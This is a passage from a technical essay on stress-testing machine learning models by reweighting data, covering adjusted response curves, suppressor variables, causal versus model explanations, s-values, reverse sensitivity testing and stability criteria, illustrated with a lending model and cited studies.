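Fixing the mean of X2 keeps the class-1 share at 50%, because the model predicts class 1 exactly when X2 is 1. But the error rate rises more than before, because holding deposits fixed puts more weight on older applicants with small deposits, and the model misclassifies half of them. An adjusted error curve, like a plain one, can therefore be steep for a feature that the model doesn't use.

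The last row of the table also has a different baseline, because removing the covariance raises the error rate from 18% to 20.3% even when the mean of X1 stays at 1. The analyst should compare 27.5% with 20.3% rather than 18%, or the effect of the stress will look too large.

### What the conditions cost

Each condition uses up effective rows. For two normal features with correlation r, shifting one mean by d standard deviations leaves these fractions of the rows:

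- exp(−d²) with no condition on the other feature
- exp(−d² / (1 − r²)) if the other mean stays fixed
- (1 − r²) × exp(−d²(1 + r²) / (1 − r²)²) if the covariance must also be zero

For the simulation's 2,000 rows and correlation of 0.5, this gives:

| Shift in standard deviations | No condition | Fixed mean | Fixed mean and zero covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 1,560 | 1,430 | 860 |
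| 1 | 740 | 530 | 160 |
| 1.64 (τ = 1) | 130 | 54 | 4 |

A curve that stays flat up to τ = 1 is weak evidence if its last point depends on about four effective rows. With a correlation of 0.9, removing the covariance reduces the effective number of rows to 19% of the total before any shift, and a shift of half a standard deviation reduces it to less than one in a million. The method therefore fails on highly correlated features, where the analyst needs it most.

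### Does this tell correlation from causation?

Bachoc and colleagues conclude that their method can distinguish correlation from causation for any machine learning predictor, and say they know of no other method that can. The simulation doesn't support such a general claim.

Zero covariance implies independence only in special cases, such as when the features are jointly normal. Suppose a lender's model flags every applicant whose income changed sharply last year. Of 100 applicants, 50 are self-employed. Income fell sharply for 25 of them, rose by the same amount for the other 25, and stayed the same for everyone else. Self-employment then has zero covariance with the change in income, because the rises and falls cancel. Raising the share of self-employed applicants from 50% to 60% still raises the flagged share from 50% to 60%, even with the average income change fixed and the covariance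 at zero. The adjusted curve therefore wrongly suggests that the model uses self-employment.

The weights also hold fixed only the features that the analyst has measured and named. In the simulation, Bachoc and colleagues knew to hold X1 fixed. If they hadn't recorded it, no condition on the remaining features could have flattened the curve for X2. With 14 features, holding the other 13 fixed takes 27 conditions (one target mean, 13 fixed means and 13 zero covariances), and few test sets are large enough for that many.

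As in their five-feature simulation, the curves are computed from the true labels, not a model's predictions. A random forest trained on those 2,000 rows might well use X2 as a partial substitute for X1, and a flat curve for the labels wouldn't show that.

Causal research uses similar weights, with explicit assumptions. Tübbicke (2020), in *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments*, computes weights that remove the correlations between a treatment, such as the dose of a drug, and other recorded characteristics, while keeping the average dose unchanged. *Beyond the Null Effect* (2026), a study of teaching quality in a US programme for young children, describes these as the KL-closest weights that meet the conditions. The researcher then compares outcomes across doses in the reweighted data, so the weights don't also have to shift the average dose by a large amount. In the simulation above,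 weights that only removed the correlations would leave 1,500 effective rows.

*Independence weights for causal inference with continuous treatments* (2021) addresses the problem of zero covariance. Its weights minimise a distance that is zero only if the treatment and the other characteristics are independent. These weights still can't balance unrecorded characteristics. They also can't help in the self-employed example, because the data contain no self-employed applicant with a steady income.

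### Causes in the model and causes in the world

"Does age matter in its own right?" can be a question about the model or about people. Freiesleben, in a dissertation on explainable AI, distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the phenomenon it models, and associations from causes. For the lender, this gives four questions:

| | The model's approvals | Repayment in the world |
|---|---|---|
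| Association | Do approvals vary with age? | Do older borrowers repay more often? |
| Cause | Does changing the age entry change the decision? | Does being older make a borrower more likely to repay? |

Reweighting answers the two questions about association, using predictions for the first and labels for the second. An analyst who can run the model can also easily answer the question about causes within it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships outside the computer. They distinguish a person's true age from the age typed into the program. Changing the typed age breaks its link with the other inputs, so the analyst can leave those inputs unchanged and doesn't need a causal theory about people.

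In one example, two yes/no features are always equal, and the model returns the first. The Shapley value that preserves the correlation between the features assigns the second one half of the credit, or 0.25 when both features are 1, while the version that ignores the correlation assigns it zero. Reweighting the rows can't separate the two features, because any weights that change one mean also change the other. Changing only the second feature in every row and rerunning the model shows that it has no effect of its own, since no prediction changes.

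Janzing and colleagues also ran a numerical test, using linear models of smartphone sensor data. They judged both kinds of Shapley value by how close they came to each feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The kind that breaks the links between features came closer, but for a linear model it equals exactly that product. Using the product as the standard therefore builds in the definition that the test is supposed to support. Their causal argument doesn't depend on the test.

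Changing an input shows only how the model responds, not what would happen in the world. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. If doctors use an explanation of the model to choose which medication to change, they assume the change would affect the patient as well as the prediction. A drug given mainly to the sickest patients could raise the predicted risk while lowering the actual risk.

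### Suppressor variables

An analyst cannot avoid these difficulties by always holding the other features fixed, because a feature may be a *suppressor variable*, which helps a model only by cancelling noise in another feature.

A lender's data could easily include an applicant's bank balance and the number of days since payday. Balances are higher just after payday, so a balance reflects both the applicant's wealth and the date of the application. The number of days since payday may be unrelated to repayment, but a good model will use it to correct the balance.

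*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus noise, x₁ = y + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly, and it needs x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁ even though x₂ is independent of the label.

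The methods disagree about x₂:

- Reweighting x₂ alone gives a flat curve, for both the predictions and the labels.
- Adding 0.2 to x₂ in every row lowers every prediction by 0.2, and the partial dependence curve has the same slope of −1.
- Permutation importance is above zero, because shuffling x₂ puts the noise back into the predictions.
- Reweighting x₂ with the mean of x₁ fixed gives a falling curve. Since y = x₁ − x₂ in every row, raising the mean of x₂ by 0.2 must lower the mean label from 0 to −0.2. The share of labels equal to 1 then falls from 50% to 40%.

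That last result is the reverse of the simulation by Bachoc and colleagues, where the plain curve was misleading and the adjusted curve was flat. The second feature has no effect on the label in either case, so the flat curve is the correct one in both. Always trusting the same kind of curve would therefore give a wrong answer in one of them.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has some statistical association with the label, so they treat the credit that partial dependence, permutation importance and several other methods give to x₂ as an error. That credit can be large. In one of their settings, where the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives x₂ a slightly larger weight than the informative feature. Their definition suits someone who wants to learn about the label, but an engineer deciding whether the sensor that measures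 x₂ needs a backup should want a method that gives x₂ credit, because the model gets worse if that sensor fails.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how a suppressor can lead to a dangerous conclusion. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast already explains the high reading. The usual Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates appear to protect against diabetes.

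Stressing carbohydrates with mean glucose fixed leads to the same mistake. With the example's numbers, the regression formula gives an initial slope of about −0.67 percentage points per gram, so raising average intake by 5 grams would seem to lower the share of patients with diabetes from 15% to about 11.7%. The plain curve is correctly flat.

Holding a common effect of two variables fixed creates an association between them. For example, breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, so they become associated when glucose is held fixed. But if a variable is a common cause of two others, holding it fixed removes a false association between them. If wealth makes people both older when they buy and more likely to repay, a lender studying the effect of age on repayment should hold wealth fixed. The data alone usually can't show whether a variable is a common effect or a common cause.

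Martin and Haufe build this causal knowledge into a new kind of Shapley value. It simulates setting the glucose reading to a given value, rather than comparing patients who happen to have the same reading. This cuts the reading's links to breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get no credit. In a second simulated example, the usual Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and the new ones reversed this. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, and a wrong diagram can give wrong answers. It also requires fitting two models for every pairing of a feature with a set of other features, which is impractical for more than a few features.

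Studying each feature alone avoids the problem with common effects but can miss features that matter only together, as in the earlier two-coin example. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two fair coins coded 0 and 1, but their example doesn't work because the first coin is informative by itself. The product averages 0.5 when that coin is 1 and is always 0 when it is 0.

### An order for the checks

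An analyst who sees a response curve rise can proceed as follows:

1. Decide whether the question concerns a forecast, the model or the world. For a forecast in which the correlated features will change as they do in the test set, keep the plain curve and stop.
2. If the model is available, change the feature in real rows, leave the other inputs alone and count the predictions that change.
3. If no prediction changes, look for the features whose weighted means moved most during the stress. Hold each of them fixed in turn, and see which one flattens the curve for the predictions.
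4. If only stored predictions are available, start with a multiple regression or fixed means. Add the covariance condition only if enough effective rows remain, and compare the result with a baseline that meets the same condition. Treat a flat or steep curve as a clue about the model, not as proof.
5. For a question about the world, draw the assumed causes before choosing what to hold fixed. Include common causes and leave out common effects. If an important common cause is missing from the data, reweighting can't answer the question, and the analyst needs an experiment or better data.

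## Finding the smallest stress that breaks the model

A response curve shows the error rate that results from a given change in a feature. The lender may instead need to start from an error rate and find the smallest change in its applicants that could produce it, and through which feature. For example, it might have to withdraw its model if the error rate reached 23.3%. The answer depends on which changes the analyst allows. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) points out that any statistical finding breaks down under arbitrary shifts, so it is more useful to find out which kind of shift breaks it.

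### Distances on the 100-row table

Raising the mean of X1 to 1.5 by exponential tilting brings the error rate to 23.3%, at a KL divergence of 0.164. Reweighting directly on errors gets there at a divergence of only 0.009. It gives each of the 18 rows that the model gets wrong a weight of 1.30 and each of the other 82 a weight of 0.93. In general, the smallest divergence that raises an error rate from e to r is

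r log(r/e) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − e)).

This formula depends only on the two error rates, so every model with an error rate of 18% is equally far from 23.3%, whatever its features. To learn about features, the analyst has to restrict the reweighting.

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) finds the smallest stress by letting only one variable's distribution change. Rows with the same value of that variable must have the same weight, as in tilting, but the weights can follow any pattern across values. The closest distribution has weights proportional to exp(λm(v)), where m(v) is the error rate among rows with value v and λ is a constant that the analyst adjusts until the overall error rate reaches the threshold. Tilting uses v itself in the exponent instead of m(v).

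The table below gives the smallest divergence that produces an error rate of 23.3% under each restriction, with the tilted mean of X1 for comparison.

| What determines the weights | KL divergence | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is wrong | 0.009 | 1.30 for errors, 0.93 for correct predictions |
| X1 and X2 together | 0.079 | 2.25 at X1 = 2 with X2 = 0, 1.08 at X1 = 2 with X2 = 1, 0.75 elsewhere |
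| X1, in any pattern | 0.145 | 1.67 at X1 = 2, 0.56 elsewhere |
| X1, by tilting its mean | 0.164 | 0.42, 0.83 and 1.67 at X1 = 0, 1 and 2 |
| X2 | Impossible | The error rate stays at 18% |

Tilting requires a larger stress than the best pattern for X1 because it increases the weight of X1 = 1 relative to X1 = 0, although errors are equally common at both values. The best pattern raises the mean of X1 only to 1.44.

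The stress in the first row of the table is so small because it makes applicants harder to classify without changing who they are. The error rate rises from 30% to 37% at X1 = 2 and from 10% to 13% at the other two values. A forecast by reweighting on X1 assumes these rates stay fixed.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler report exp(−KL) instead of the divergence and call it the *s-value*. It is close to 1 if a tiny shift is enough to reach the threshold and 0 if no shift can reach it. They suggest treating s-values above 0.6, or divergences below 0.51, as a sign of instability. For the 23.3% threshold, the s-value is 0.87 for X1 and 0 for X2.

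The method was applied to a US job programme of the 1970s, run as a field experiment with 722 participants. The programme raised later earnings by an estimated $820. Shifting the distribution of any one of five recorded characteristics, including age, education and previous earnings, could make the average effect negative. This change of sign isn't surprising, because the original estimate was only about 1.7 standard errors above zero.

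Their second experiment supports the method better. They divided the participants into two groups with very different estimated effects, about $1,640 and −$850. They then took a sample mostly from the second group and reweighted it to match the remaining members of the first group on average age, education and previous earnings, the three characteristics to which the effect was most sensitive. This brought the estimate closer to the effect among those remaining members. A lender could similarly use the distances to decide which features of its future applicants to forecast first.

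### Stressing the output and watching the inputs

Insurers and banks have long worked backwards from a bad outcome. In *reverse stress testing*, which regulators also use, a company starts from a result such as the loss of its capital and looks for scenarios that would cause it. Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2019), in *Reverse sensitivity testing*, start from an unacceptable distribution of results instead of a single bad outcome:

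1. Simulate many scenarios, and store the inputs and the output of each.
2. Choose an unacceptable value for a risk measure of the output, such as its 90% quantile.
3. Find the KL-closest weights that produce this value.
4. Compare each input's distribution before and after the reweighting.

The output is most sensitive to the inputs whose distributions change most. To compare inputs, Pesenti and colleagues divide the rise in each input's mean by the largest rise the same weights could produce if reassigned among the scenarios. If the mean falls, they divide the fall by the largest possible fall and add a minus sign. The score therefore runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the input's units.

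In the 100-row table, reweighting on errors moves the mean of X1 from 1 to 1.029 and leaves the mean of X2 at 0.5. Giving the 18 large weights to rows with X1 = 2 would have raised the mean of X1 to 1.065. The score for X1 is therefore 0.029 / 0.065, or 0.44, and the score for X2 is 0.

For an error rate, these scores add little to the slopes of the response curves. Raising the rate from e to r shifts the mean of a feature by

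(r − e) / (e(1 − e)) × Cov(x, error),

and the slope of the error curve at zero stress uses the same covariance. The threshold also cancels out of the score, so X1 would get 0.44 for any unacceptable error rate above 18%.

When the stressed quantity is a quantile of a loss, the threshold matters because it determines which scenarios get the extra weight. Pesenti and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that has two lines of business. Inflation multiplies the losses from both, and a reinsurer covers up to 30 units of the total loss above 380. The fourth input is the share of this cover that the insurer loses if the reinsurer defaults. Defaults tend to be worse when losses are high. They computed the weights on 100,000 simulated scenarios that raise the 90% quantile of the insurer's net loss by 10%.

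| Input | Mean before | Mean after | Score | Score with independent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, first line | 150 | 156 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Losses, second line | 200 | 201 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Inflation factor | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of cover lost in default | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The first line of business matters most, partly because its losses vary more than the second line's. The reinsurer's default ranks second, mainly because it tends to coincide with large losses. When all the inputs are independent, the default's score falls from 0.60 to 0.07. Reverse analysis therefore mixes an input's own effect with the effects of correlated inputs, as reweighting on a feature does.

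The ranking can also change with the stress. When the insurer's 90% quantile falls by 20% instead of rising, default has the largest absolute score, at −0.93, ahead of the first line at −0.83.

An input can change a lot when the analyst stresses the output but have little effect on the output when the analyst stresses the input. To check for this, Pesenti and colleagues give the largest weights to the scenarios with the highest values of the input and measure how much the mean output rises. In a version of the example that also raised the average loss beyond the 90% quantile, stressing the output and stressing the inputs ranked the inputs in the same order.

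*Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal, 2023) extends the approach to claims that arrive over time. An insurer can use the method to find how severe a shock to one part of its portfolio partway through the year must be for total losses to exceed a limit at the end of the year.

*Stress Testing with f-divergences* (Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas, 2026) covers both directions of stress test with a family of distances that includes KL. Pesenti and colleagues note that every distance in the family with a strictly convex f gives the same weights when the target is the probability of an event, so the choice of distance doesn't affect reweighting on errors. It does affect the weights when the target is a feature's mean. Under the chi-square divergence, which averages the squared differences of the weights from 1, the weights that raise the mean of X1 to 1.5 are 0.375, 1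 and 1.625, and the error rate is 23.0% instead of 23.3%.

### Letting rows move as well

Reweighting can't produce applicants unlike those in the test set. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, therefore allow the rows to move and change weight at the same time. Each row i moves from x_i to x_i*, keeps its label and gets a weight w_i. Their stability criterion is the smallest possible value of

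(1/n) Σ [θ₁ w_i ‖x_i* − x_i‖² + θ₂ (w_i log w_i − w_i + 1)],

subject to two conditions: the weights average 1, and the weighted average loss on the moved rows, such as their error rate, is at least r. A higher value means a more stable model.

The first term is the squared distance that the rows move, and the second averages to the KL divergence of the weights. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ (theta) multiply these terms to set the penalty on each kind of change. If θ₁ is infinite, rows can't move, and the criterion is θ₂ times the smallest KL divergence. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights stay equal and only the rows can move. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant, so lowering one penalty raises the other.

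One test of this method used 200 simulated points in two classes. When the points could only be reweighted, a few near the model's decision boundary got most of the weight. Many points had to move a long way to reach the target loss when only moving was allowed. With the penalties for reweighting and moving both set to 0.4, the points moved a moderate distance and no small group dominated.

For an error rate, the calculation reduces to a search for one number, h. Let d_i be the smallest squared distance that row i must move before the model gets it wrong, or 0 if the model is already wrong. The criterion is the largest value, over all h ≥ 0, of

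hr − θ₂ log[(1/n) Σ exp(max(h − θ₁d_i, 0) / θ₂)].

At the best h, rows with θ₁d_i below h move just far enough to become errors, and the others don't move. The weights are proportional to the exponentials in the sum.

For a linear classifier, d_i is easy to calculate from the distance to the decision boundary. For a neural network, Blanchet and colleagues alternate between searching for harmful moves by gradient ascent and updating h. If the search misses the shortest harmful move, the criterion makes the model look more stable than it is.

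They used the criterion to compare three ways of training a small neural network to predict incomes above $50,000 from Californian census data. The methods were ordinary training, *adversarial training*, which prepares a model for altered inputs, and *tilted training*, which gives more weight to cases with high losses. They used 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. The threshold was an average cross-entropy loss of 3, which a model would reach if it gave the true class a probability of about 5% in every case.

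Adversarial training and tilted training both made the network more stable than ordinary training did. Adversarial training did better when moving rows carried a small penalty, and tilted training did better when reweighting them did. The results were similar for predicting public health insurance and deaths from COVID-19. It is reassuring for the criterion that each method did best against the kind of change it was designed for, but a loss of 3 is far higher than most users would tolerate.

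### Ranking features by the criterion

To score one feature, Blanchet and colleagues put an infinite penalty on moving any other. The model is easiest to break through the features with the lowest scores. The infinite penalty doesn't restrict the weights, which can still depend on anything, including whether the model is wrong, so no feature can score higher than the penalty for reweighting directly on errors.

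Blanchet and colleagues ranked features using θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0.25 and a threshold of 40%. Suppose the model in the table tests whether X2 exceeds 0.5, so that moving X2 by half a unit changes the prediction. With the same settings, X1 scores 0.0330 and X2 scores 0.0326. The model ignores X1 and depends entirely on X2, yet the scores differ by only about 1%, because in both cases the smallest stress reaches the threshold almost entirely by giving more weight to cases the model already gets wrong.

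With equal weights, the analyst can break the model by moving X2 in 22 rows, at a cost of 0.055 with θ₁ = 1, but no change to X1 can break it. Reweighting by one feature at a time gives the opposite ranking, since it can reach the 23.3% threshold with X1 but not with X2. The analyst should therefore run the two restricted calculations separately instead of combining free weights with restricted moves.

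Blanchet and colleagues ranked features in the same three tasks, using a logistic regression and a neural network for each. In the income task, the logistic regression was 83% accurate and the network 82%, and both were notably sensitive to the feature marking people as American Indian. The network's accuracy fell to 72% in the racial group where it performed worst. Adversarial training that altered only the American Indian feature raised that group's accuracy more than training that altered all the racial features. The same feature stood out in the insurance task, where the targeted training again helped most.

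These experiments show that the ranking can point to a useful repair, but not that the models discriminate through this feature. A low score means a small change to the entry, possibly to a fraction that no real person has, flips many predictions. It doesn't measure how accurate the model is for people in that group.

In the insurance task, the network was less sensitive to its features than the logistic regression, and Blanchet and colleagues attribute this to the task and the type of model. The fixed threshold of 40% error is a simpler explanation. The network was 71% accurate and the regression 67%, so they started 11 and 7 percentage points below the threshold. Reweighting on errors alone would take a stress of about 0.007 for the network and 0.003 for the regression. These values are upper limits on each model's scores, and the regression's limit is less than half the network's. To compare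 models fairly, the analyst could set each threshold a fixed distance above the model's own error rate, though the stress needed would still vary somewhat with the starting rate.

The COVID-19 data covered 6,882 patients in Brazil, with 29 features. Both models were very sensitive to age. The logistic regression was highly accurate for patients under 40 and those aged 70 or over, but it tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old, whatever their symptoms. Its macro F1 score, which counts both outcomes equally, was therefore low in these groups. Training a separate regression for each age group raised that score substantially. Age strongly affects the risk of dying from COVID-19, so sensitivity to it wasn't a fault in itself, but it led Blanchet and colleagues to groups in which the model made too little use of other information.

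Monteiro and Loubes (2026) build on the same optimal transport theory but keep the forward direction, so they don't need to choose which error rate counts as unacceptable.

### From a distance back to a curve

A threshold puts features on a common scale, which response curves alone don't do. The lender can choose one error limit and record, for each feature, the smallest KL divergence that raises the model's error to that limit. For some features, like X2 in the table, no stress raises the error that far.

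The distance doesn't show the direction of the change, so the lender can't tell from X1's 0.145 whether older or younger applicants would cause the problem. The response curve shows that only older ones would. If a higher mean and a lower mean could each break the model, the smallest distance would describe only the nearer of the two. The distance also doesn't show whether the error rate climbs steadily towards the limit or jumps just before it.

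The closest change isn't necessarily the most likely one, although Pesenti and colleagues describe the KL-closest model as the most plausible one that produces the stress. A small KL distance only means that the change is hard to detect. By the earlier 20-to-1 standard, an observer would need about 330 applicants with known outcomes to notice the reweighting on errors, compared with 18 applicants for the shift in age. But a lender whose applicants are getting older has a reason to expect the shift in age, even though it is the larger change, and may have none to expect the reweighting. The lender can use the distances to decide which curves to examine first, then mark its forecast for each feature on the curve and see how close the error rate comes to the limit.
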